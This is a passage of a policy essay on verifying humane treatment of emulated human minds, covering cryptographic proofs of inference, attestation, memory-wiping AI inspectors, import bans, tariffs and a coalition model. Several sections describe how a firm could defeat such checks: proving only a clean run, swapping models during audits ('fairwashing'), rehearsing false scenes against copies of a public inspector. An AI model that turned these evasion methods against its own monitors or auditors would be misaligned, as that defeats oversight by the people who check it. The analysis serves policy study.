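A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. The firm would first publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that identifies one saved mind without revealing it. Each proof would refer to that commitment, and a customer could check the proof without trusting the firm or a chip manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs, and suggested that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

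These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a language model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, though the two systems use different methods and hardware. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself.

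That may be too expensive for routine use. In the earlier example, a well-treated emulation cost $3 per hour of work, and a human engineer cost $100. If proofs for emulations had the same overhead and the whole $3 went on computing, proving all of her computation would add between $123 and $150 an hour. Proving a randomly chosen 1 percent of her time would add less than $2 an hour. Nobody knows whether a brain emulation's computation would be as easy to prove as a language model's.

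The firm could still cheat while providing a valid proof. Song explains that a proof shows possession of a valid record of a computation and is "not about which GPU executed what". The firm could make a frightened copy solve a problem, give the answer to a rested copy to write out, and prove only the second run. The proof would be correct even though the customer was buying forced labor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trick called fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model but substitutes an unbiased one during an audit.

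Proofs that save computation by checking only samples can also miss large errors. Under FlashProve-Next's default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of the computing behind it was wrong. This is good enough to catch a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it is a poor standard for detecting abuse, since an employer can terrify someone in a few minutes.

A proof could provide some evidence about the engineer's treatment if it covered everything she saw and heard. The firm could then prove that an agreed program had searched those inputs and found no threats, without publishing the inputs. But someone would have to write a program that reliably recognized threats, including veiled ones that only she would understand.

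### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest having a digital mind do the inspection. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

Unlike the other tools, such an inspector could understand a veiled threat, compare the engineer's story with her records, and look for signs that she was hiding fear. If it reported only yes or no, the firm's trade secrets would be fairly safe.

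The inspector would still depend on the firm to show it every machine, run it unaltered and deliver its report. Attestation could help with the last two, subject to the weaknesses already described. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. If the inspector were public, the firm could also run copies of it, show them thousands of false scenes and keep the scene that fooled them most often.

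Both governments would have to trust the inspector as well. For AIs that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman propose that the technically weaker side design the system and the stronger side check it, because the weaker side might miss a trap hidden in the other's design. The same arrangement could work here if the weaker side could build an inspector. Nobody can build one now. If someone does, the inspector may itself need protection, because it would lose its memories after every visit.

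### Why her own word is weak evidence

Interviews with workers helped to expose conditions at Top Glove. They would be much less reliable with emulations, because a firm could choose which copy the inspector met. It could rehearse the interview with a thousand copies and present the one who gave the best answers. It could also edit that copy to praise the firm, which is a form of the engineered consent discussed earlier.

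A firm that had threatened an emulation could restore a copy of her saved the day before the first threat. The copy would truthfully say that nobody had ever threatened her, so a lie detector would not help.

A complaint would be better evidence than praise, because the firm has a strong reason to prevent complaints. It would not be conclusive, since a competitor could steal a copy of the emulation and edit her to make false accusations. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. An independent trustee could keep the engineer's original scan, and an inspector could start a copy from it and ask her to examine what the firm had done to later copies. That would make undisclosed editing easier to find, though the trustee would need the firm's current copies for comparison.

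Human employees could also report abuse. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but say that success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A firm could staff its management with copies of one very loyal person, which would leave few potential whistleblowers.

### What an alarm would be worth

Even a fairly good test would wrongly flag many honest employers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of 1,000 jobs involve mistreatment, and a test catches 80 percent of those jobs but also flags 10 percent of the others.

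| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreatment | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No mistreatment | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged jobs, or 47 percent, are true cases. False alarms outnumber true cases because there are nine times as many jobs without mistreatment as with it. If only 1 percent of jobs involved mistreatment, about 7 percent of the jobs the same test flagged would be true cases.

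A 47 percent chance might be enough for a withhold release order, but it falls just short of the more-likely-than-not standard in ordinary civil cases. Officials could test the flagged jobs again. If the second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first, 64 true cases and nine false ones would remain, so 88 percent of the accusations would be right. But the two tests would miss 36 of the 100 true cases, and if both relied on the firm's logs, their errors would probably not be independent.

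### What a presumption changes

A presumption like the one for Xinjiang would put the burden of proof on the seller, so a country with an import ban could refuse all work from places that did not allow inspection.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 jobs in the illustration come from a country that refuses inspectors, and that these include 80 of the 100 cases of mistreatment. Excluding all 200 would stop as many cases as the test did without anyone having to look inside a computer, but it would turn away 120 honest jobs instead of 90. If mistreatment were equally common everywhere, the same exclusion would stop only 20 cases and turn away 180 honest jobs. A government should therefore have good evidence that mistreatment is concentrated in a place before it presumes that all work from there involves it.

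Refusing inspection can be part of that evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for treating refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The inference is fair only if an honest employer could reasonably have agreed to the inspection. An honest firm might refuse to show its customers' designs to foreign officials, for example, but it would have no good reason to refuse an inspector that could report only yes or no.

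State-imposed forced labor shows why letting inspectors in may not be enough. End Uyghur Forced Labour's *Conducting Human Rights Due Diligence in relation to State Imposed Forced Labour* argues that where workers and auditors are not free, as in Xinjiang, a clean audit is no evidence that forced labor is absent. The group campaigns on the issue, but the European Commission largely agrees in its 2026 guidelines. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines call audits under such conditions "deeply compromised" and suggest that ending the business relationship may be the only workable response.

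A government that organized the abuse of emulations would have even more control over what inspectors saw. It could own the building, supply the chips, run the power meters and choose which copy answered questions. Ansari found that none of the 20 mechanisms in the review, including attestation and cryptographic proofs, was adequate against a highly capable state running the AI system. A country with an import ban should not accept such a government's certificates just because they carry a valid digital signature.

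*End Uyghur Forced Labour* recommends comparing customs records, company reports, public data and independent research when direct information is unreliable. For emulations, officials could compare a firm's purchases of chips and electricity with the number of workers it declared, and seek testimony from former staff or escaped copies. This might establish that a country had a serious problem, but it would rarely show who had made a particular file.

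Honest sellers would bear much of the cost of a presumption of forced labor. They would need approved chips, records going back years, and perhaps proofs for some of their work. But they might have an easier way out than a decent employer in Xinjiang, because they could move their emulations to a data center in a country that allowed inspection, if the first country permitted the move. A small firm could rent an inspected data center instead of paying to certify its own.

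Privacy is a harder problem. Ansari points out that monitoring each use of an AI model affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring how a company trained it. An emulation's records would be more intimate still, since they could include everything she had seen, heard and thought. Some proofs could also expose the mind itself. Solberg's are meant for models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are already public, and would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. For the engineer, the equivalent of the weights would be the wiring of her brain, which someone could use to copy her without authorization. FlashProve hides the weights, so a law could require proofs of that kind. The law could also require the firm to encrypt the engineer's records and let inspectors open only those they chose at random or those relevant to a specific complaint.

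## How many countries would have to join for a ban to work?

How much the member countries buy matters more than how many there are. In the simple model below, a ban on products made by mistreated workers protects only the workers who serve the banning countries. A ban on everything sold by firms that mistreat workers can make good treatment profitable everywhere, but only if the members account for more than three-quarters of demand. Many governments have promised import bans since 2025, largely under American pressure, but few have enforced one.

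### A model of one firm

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose the engineering firm sells each unit of work for 110. A unit costs 100 to produce if the firm treats its emulations humanely and 70 if it mistreats them, so the profit is either 10 or 40. A share *s* of world demand comes from countries with a ban. If one of them detects that mistreated emulations did the work, the firm receives nothing for the unit but has already spent 70 on producing it.

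The firm could try to pass off tainted work as clean. If officials detect a share *d* of such sales, the average profit is 110 × (1 − *d*) − 70, or 40 − 110*d*. Humane work would earn 10, so evasion is more profitable only if *d* is below 30/110, or about 27 percent.

Penalties and resale change this figure greatly. If a country also fined the firm 220 for each detected sale, evasion would stop paying once officials caught 9 percent of sales. But if the firm could resell refused work elsewhere for 90, evasion would be more profitable than humane production even if officials caught every sale, because the firm would still make 20 on each. This is why the EU's rule against exporting banned products is valuable, though it would be hard to apply to a file the seller still has.

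If detection is good enough to stop evasion, the firm can set up separate supply lines, as the solar industry did. It earns 10 on humane work for the banning countries and 40 on everything else, for an average of 40 − 30*s*, where *s* is the banning countries' share of demand. That is more than 10 unless every buyer is in a banning country. With 60 percent of demand in banning countries, the firm would average 22 and keep mistreating the emulations who do the other 40 percent of the work.

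Suppose the banning countries refuse everything from a firm that mistreats any of its emulations. The firm can treat all of them well and earn 10 on every sale, or give up the banning countries and earn 40 on each remaining sale. Averaged over world demand, the second option earns 40 × (1 − *s*), which is 16 if the banning countries have 60 percent of demand and 8 if they have 80 percent. Full compliance is more profitable only if *s* is above 75 percent.

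A ban on whole firms also makes weak inspection more useful, because one discovery ends all the firm's sales in the banning countries. If officials had a 1 percent chance of detecting each tainted sale, and the checks were independent, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a firm that made 100 such sales.

The 75 percent threshold holds only if the firm cannot split itself in two. If it could, it would earn 40 − 30*s* again and have no reason to reform.

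### What the model leaves out

The model uses a fixed price of 110, and the result depends heavily on that price. The table varies only the price and keeps production costs the same.

| Price | Profit from humane work | Profit from mistreatment | Share of demand needed for a ban on whole firms | Detection needed to deter evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 31 | 97% | 30% |
| 110 | 10 | 40 | 75% | 27% |
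| 130 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 23% |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 23% | 15% |

When the price of emulated work is high, even a firm that treats its workers well has a lot to lose from exclusion, so emulation firms could be easiest to influence when the industry is new. In the earlier example, an hour of work cost $100 from a human engineer, $3 from a well-treated emulation and $1 from a mistreated one. If firms at first sold emulated work for nearly $100 an hour, humane treatment would cut their hourly profit only from about $99 to $97, and a ban could make compliance more profitable even if its members accounted for only a little over 2 percent of demand. If competition among emulation firms later pushed the price down to $3.30, members would need 87 percent of demand.

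Competition could also divide the market without any firm splitting itself. Suppose rival firms that mistreat their emulations push the price outside the banning countries down to 75. A humane producer would lose 25 on every sale there, so it would sell only in the banning countries and leave the rest of the market to abusive firms. A coalition with 60 percent of demand would then protect the emulations who do about 60 percent of the work, or a smaller share if low prices led other countries to buy more. This seems more realistic than a single firm choosing one policy for the whole world, so a coalition should not count on abuse disappearing once its share of demand passes some threshold.

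The model also treats all demand outside the coalition alike, but the permissive country is itself a buyer and the country least likely to join. If it accounts for 30 percent of world demand, *s* can never exceed 70 percent. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, and the EU and China a little over a sixth each. If demand for emulated work followed the same pattern and the United States were the permissive country, all other countries combined would barely reach the threshold. This possibility deserves attention because the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed mostly expected the first digital minds to come from the United States and China.

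However, the model does not account for reputation. European purchases of Chinese cotton goods fell after the American ban, although the EU had no ban of its own, so a coalition may influence some buyers in countries that never join it.

### Promises of bans

The United States has spread its own ban mainly through trade agreements. In the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020, Canada and Mexico committed to prohibiting imports made with forced labor. Canada's ban took effect that July. According to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Import Ban Legislation Resources*, Canadian border officers have detained about 50 shipments since 2021 and refused only one after review. Mexico adopted its rules in 2023 and relaxed some of the evidence requirements in October 2025, but it has not publicly reported stopping any shipment. Murphy calls implementation in the two countries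 "negligible". Neither country should count for much in an estimate of *s*, because a firm can ignore a ban that almost never stops a shipment.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-35 in June 2026 to strengthen its ban on forced-labor imports. The bill would authorize a public list of products, components, countries and regions with a risk of forced labor, and would let officers stop shipments linked to them. It contains no presumption that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor. The foreign minister would decide what to list, so enforcement could depend on Canada's willingness to offend the country concerned. That would seriously weaken a ban aimed at a powerful permissive country.

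By Murphy's count, the United States signed trade agreements or frameworks that mention forced-labor imports or related "non-market practices" with as many as 14 countries in 2025 and 2026. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) counts 10 partners that have agreed to enact a ban, including Argentina, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. El Salvador had amended its customs code by March 2026, but the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region reports that most of the promises have not yet become domestic law or a working enforcement system.

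Most of these countries buy a small share of the world's goods, so they would add little to *s*. They could still matter because several finish goods for richer markets. If Bangladesh refused yarn and fabric made from Xinjiang cotton, the cotton could no longer reach American shops in Bangladeshi shirts. Similarly, a country that made machines for export could help an emulation ban by refusing designs from mistreated engineers, even if it bought few of the machines itself.

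Some large buyers, including Britain, Japan and Australia, have made no such promise and have no general import ban. But Britain has moved in that direction through its courts. In 2024 its Court of Appeal ruled that prosecutors can charge companies with trading in criminal property if they import goods they know or suspect to be the product of crimes such as forced labor. When the EU's ban starts to apply in December 2027, at least the United States, the EU, Canada and Mexico will have bans in force. Together they account for a little under half of the world economy. So far only the United States has stopped large numbers of shipments.

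Murphy is more hopeful. She points out that human rights groups campaigned for import bans for years before the recent American pressure. She compares the present to 2000, when countries adopted a common protocol against human trafficking although many could not yet enforce it fully. The comparison supports the idea that weak laws can improve. But an unenforced import ban gives an abusive employer time to find customers, and emulations could live through many years of their own time while officials learned to enforce it.

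### The tariffs of July 2026

In July 2026 the United States began using tariffs to penalize countries that lack a ban on forced-labor imports. It imposed them on 60 economies that supply 99.4 percent of its imports, using Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows action against unfair foreign trade practices. The rate is 10 percent for economies that have a full or partial ban or have promised a ban in a trade agreement, and 12.5 percent for the rest, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR to Implement Tariffs in Section 301 Forced Labor Investigations* (2026).

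US officials argue that forced labor abroad harms workers and gives their employers an unfair advantage over American producers. According to USTR's fact sheet, the United States is the only country that has adopted and effectively enforces a ban on importing goods made with forced labor. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that "decades of moral suasion" had not removed forced labor from supply chains, and welcomed the partners that had moved quickly to adopt bans (USTR). Some countries enacted bans during the investigations, according to the fact sheet, so the pressure has had some effect on legislation, whatever its other purposes.

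Critics say the other purpose was the main one. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency economic powers to impose tariffs. President Trump immediately imposed a temporary 10 percent global tariff under a different law. In May the Court of International Trade held that tariff unlawful too, but gave relief to only three importers (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, 2026, *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*). The forced-labor tariffs followed when the temporary ones expired.

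Four small businesses and 25 states led by Democrats have sued over the forced-labor tariffs. Knauth (2026), in *US trade court to weigh challenge to Trump's forced labor tariffs*, reports that they call forced labor a pretext for reviving the power the Supreme Court had denied the president. Their evidence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs Challenged in New Lawsuits* (2026), includes that the new rates closely track the old ones and are nearly uniform, although the 60 economies have very different records. The states also object that no economy can escape the tariff by reforming, because even those taking action pay 10 percent, according to Construction Dive.

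The government replies that it investigated each partner and found tariffs justified in every case. Reuters' *U.S. trade court probes Trump's 'forced labour' tariffs* (2026) reports that at a hearing on September 30, the government's lawyer said it did not have to show "with metaphysical certainty" that forced labor burdened American commerce. The businesses' lawyer contrasted the new tariffs with those of Trump's first term, when USTR wrote a report on each country and tailored the tariffs to each one. The judges could strike the tariffs down or send them back for a fuller investigation.

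Reuters expected a written ruling within weeks. Thompson Hine's *Tariffs/Trade Policy*, a list of trade news through November 17, includes no decision. But the list also omits the September hearing, so it is only weak evidence that the tariffs were still in place on that date.

The pretext argument is plausible, given the timing and the rates, but the tariffs would be badly designed for protecting workers even if the motive were sincere. A country that adopts a ban lowers its tariff rate by 2.5 percentage points, which on $10 billion of exports is up to $250 million a year, enough to justify passing a law. But a country that promises a ban pays the same rate as one that enforces a ban, so the tariff gives it little reason to spend money on inspectors. IELP Blog's *Will There Be Further Adjustments to the Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026) suggests that governments that improve their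 laws or enforcement might have a narrower ground for challenging the tariffs.

The tariffs also apply equally to good and bad employers. In the model, a 12.5 percent tariff on a price of 110 is 13.75. A firm that had to absorb all of it would lose 3.75 on each unit of humane work but earn 26.25 on each unit of abusive work. Buyers would probably pay part of the tariff, but the abusive firm could always bear it more easily. A ban stops only the abusive product.

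Exemptions narrow the tariffs further. Goods that enter duty-free from Canada or Mexico under the North American agreement are exempt, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026), although neither country does much to enforce its own ban. Certain products that the United States cannot make or grow in sufficient quantities are also exempt, on the same reasoning as the old "consumptive demand" exception to Section 307. The tariffs apply only to goods, and they exempt informational materials, so a similar measure would have little effect on a country whose main export was emulated work.

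### Slave-grown sugar in Britain

A country that adopts a ban for moral reasons may still drop it when its own people want cheaper goods. Britain freed the enslaved workers in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, but Cuba and Brazil went on growing sugar with slaves at lower cost. High duties on foreign sugar, which predated abolition and had mainly protected colonial planters, kept most Cuban and Brazilian sugar out of British shops. In 1844 Parliament added a moral distinction by cutting the duty on foreign sugar grown by free workers. From 1845 the duty on that sugar was about 23 shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds), compared with 63 shillings for foreign sugar grown by slaves.

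That distinction lasted two years. The Sugar Duties Act of 1846 set a single duty of 21 shillings on all foreign sugar, which would fall in steps to the colonial rate. Parliament later delayed the last step until 1854. The act's supporters wanted free trade and cheaper food, and Parliament had voted earlier that summer to repeal the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. Supporters also accused their opponents of inconsistency, since British mills were spinning slave-grown American cotton and British refiners were processing slave-grown sugar for export. Abolitionists disagreed about the duties because some were free traders.

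Britain bought much more Cuban and Brazilian sugar after the act, and many Caribbean planters went bankrupt. The British Foreign Office estimated that the number of enslaved Africans landed in Brazil rose from about 20,000 in 1845 to about 50,000 in 1846 and 60,000 in 1848. The act cannot have caused all of this increase, because it became law only in August 1846 and coffee planters bought many of the captives. But opening the largest sugar market in Europe to slave-grown sugar very probably made slavery more profitable. The slave trade to Brazil collapsed after 1850, when Britain sent warships into Brazilian waters and Brazil began to enforce its own ban.

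A banning country would face similar pressure over emulations. Its voters would pay more for software and machines, while the emulations who benefited would live abroad and have no vote. The British duties survived for a time because they served planters as well as abolitionists, and they fell when the planters lost influence. An emulation ban might likewise depend on support from domestic firms that want protection from cheap competitors, but those firms would also want to keep out the work of well-treated foreign emulations.

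A larger coalition might be no more stable than a smaller one, because as more countries refused work done by abused emulations, the price of that work elsewhere would fall and each member would save more by leaving. If humane work cost 110 inside the coalition and abusive work cost 75 outside, a country that left would save 35 per unit. The European Commission made a similar argument for the 2026 cuts to the due diligence directive.

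In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied the same difficulty in climate policy by modeling groups of countries that agree to limit emissions. Without penalties for outsiders, countries had so much to gain by leaving that only weak agreements survived, but a modest tariff on goods from non-members could hold a large group together. The same approach would probably work for emulations, but only if members are exempt from the tariff. The American tariffs of 2026 apply a 10 percent rate even to countries that have adopted a ban, which gives those countries much less reason to keep it.

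### Whether anything short of a singleton is enough

A coalition that held together might still shrink relative to the rest of the world. Nick Bostrom makes a general version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines digital minds that can copy themselves whenever they can pay for the computers. Some spend part of their income on friendship, play and other things that make life worth living. Others spend everything on work and more copies. The minds that only work will multiply faster, until hardly any of the others are left. This could happen without anyone wanting it, and each step may look like a sensible response to competition.

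Taxes or laws could in principle correct this by making leisure less costly or constant work less profitable. But a country that adopted them alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose the power to protect anyone. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could reliably control the process over the long run. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent challenges to itself. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he writes that it could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a universally shared, self-enforcing moral code.

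A second invented example applies the argument to import bans. A coalition starts with 80 percent of world demand and grows by 5 percent a year, while the permissive countries grow by 10 percent. The coalition's share would fall below the model's 75 percent threshold in a little over six years and to half in about 30. If the work of emulations made economies grow much faster than they do now, the gap in growth rates could be larger and the coalition's share could fall more quickly.

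The growth gap is the weakest part of the argument. Countries with strong labor laws have stayed rich for a century, partly because healthy and educated people produce more. Rest and security might make emulated engineers more productive too, in which case protection would slow growth less than it seems. But those countries have never had to compete with employers who could copy their workers. Bostrom's argument also concerns the very long run. A coalition that fell behind slowly might protect an enormous number of emulations before it lost its influence.

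An import ban could narrow the gap, because a permissive country that sold less abroad would have less to invest. The coalition could do more by controlling what the permissive country buys. Only a few companies in a few countries make advanced computer chips. If those countries joined, they could refuse to sell chips to places that mistreated emulations, which would limit how many emulations could run there. This restriction would work until the permissive country built its own chip industry, and mistreated emulated engineers could help it do so.

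An import ban can't protect emulations whose work never leaves the permissive country. They might run its factories, do its research or design its weapons, and these are the uses most likely to increase its power. If the coalition's safety depended on matching those weapons, its members would have a strong reason to drop their own protections for emulations, much as Bostrom expects. They could avoid this only if they could afford to defend themselves with a smaller economy, or if they and the permissive country could agree on limits that both sides could check.

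Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could be good or bad. Employers couldn't escape its rules by moving to another country, which would help emulations if those rules protected them. But if the singleton permitted mistreatment, emulations would have nowhere to flee, and no foreign customers could put pressure on their employers. A stable alliance of the leading powers could also count as a singleton if it could prevent challenges from everyone else. Countries might reach that point by gradually enlarging a coalition against forced labor, but the largest economies would have to join, including any that profited from the abuse.
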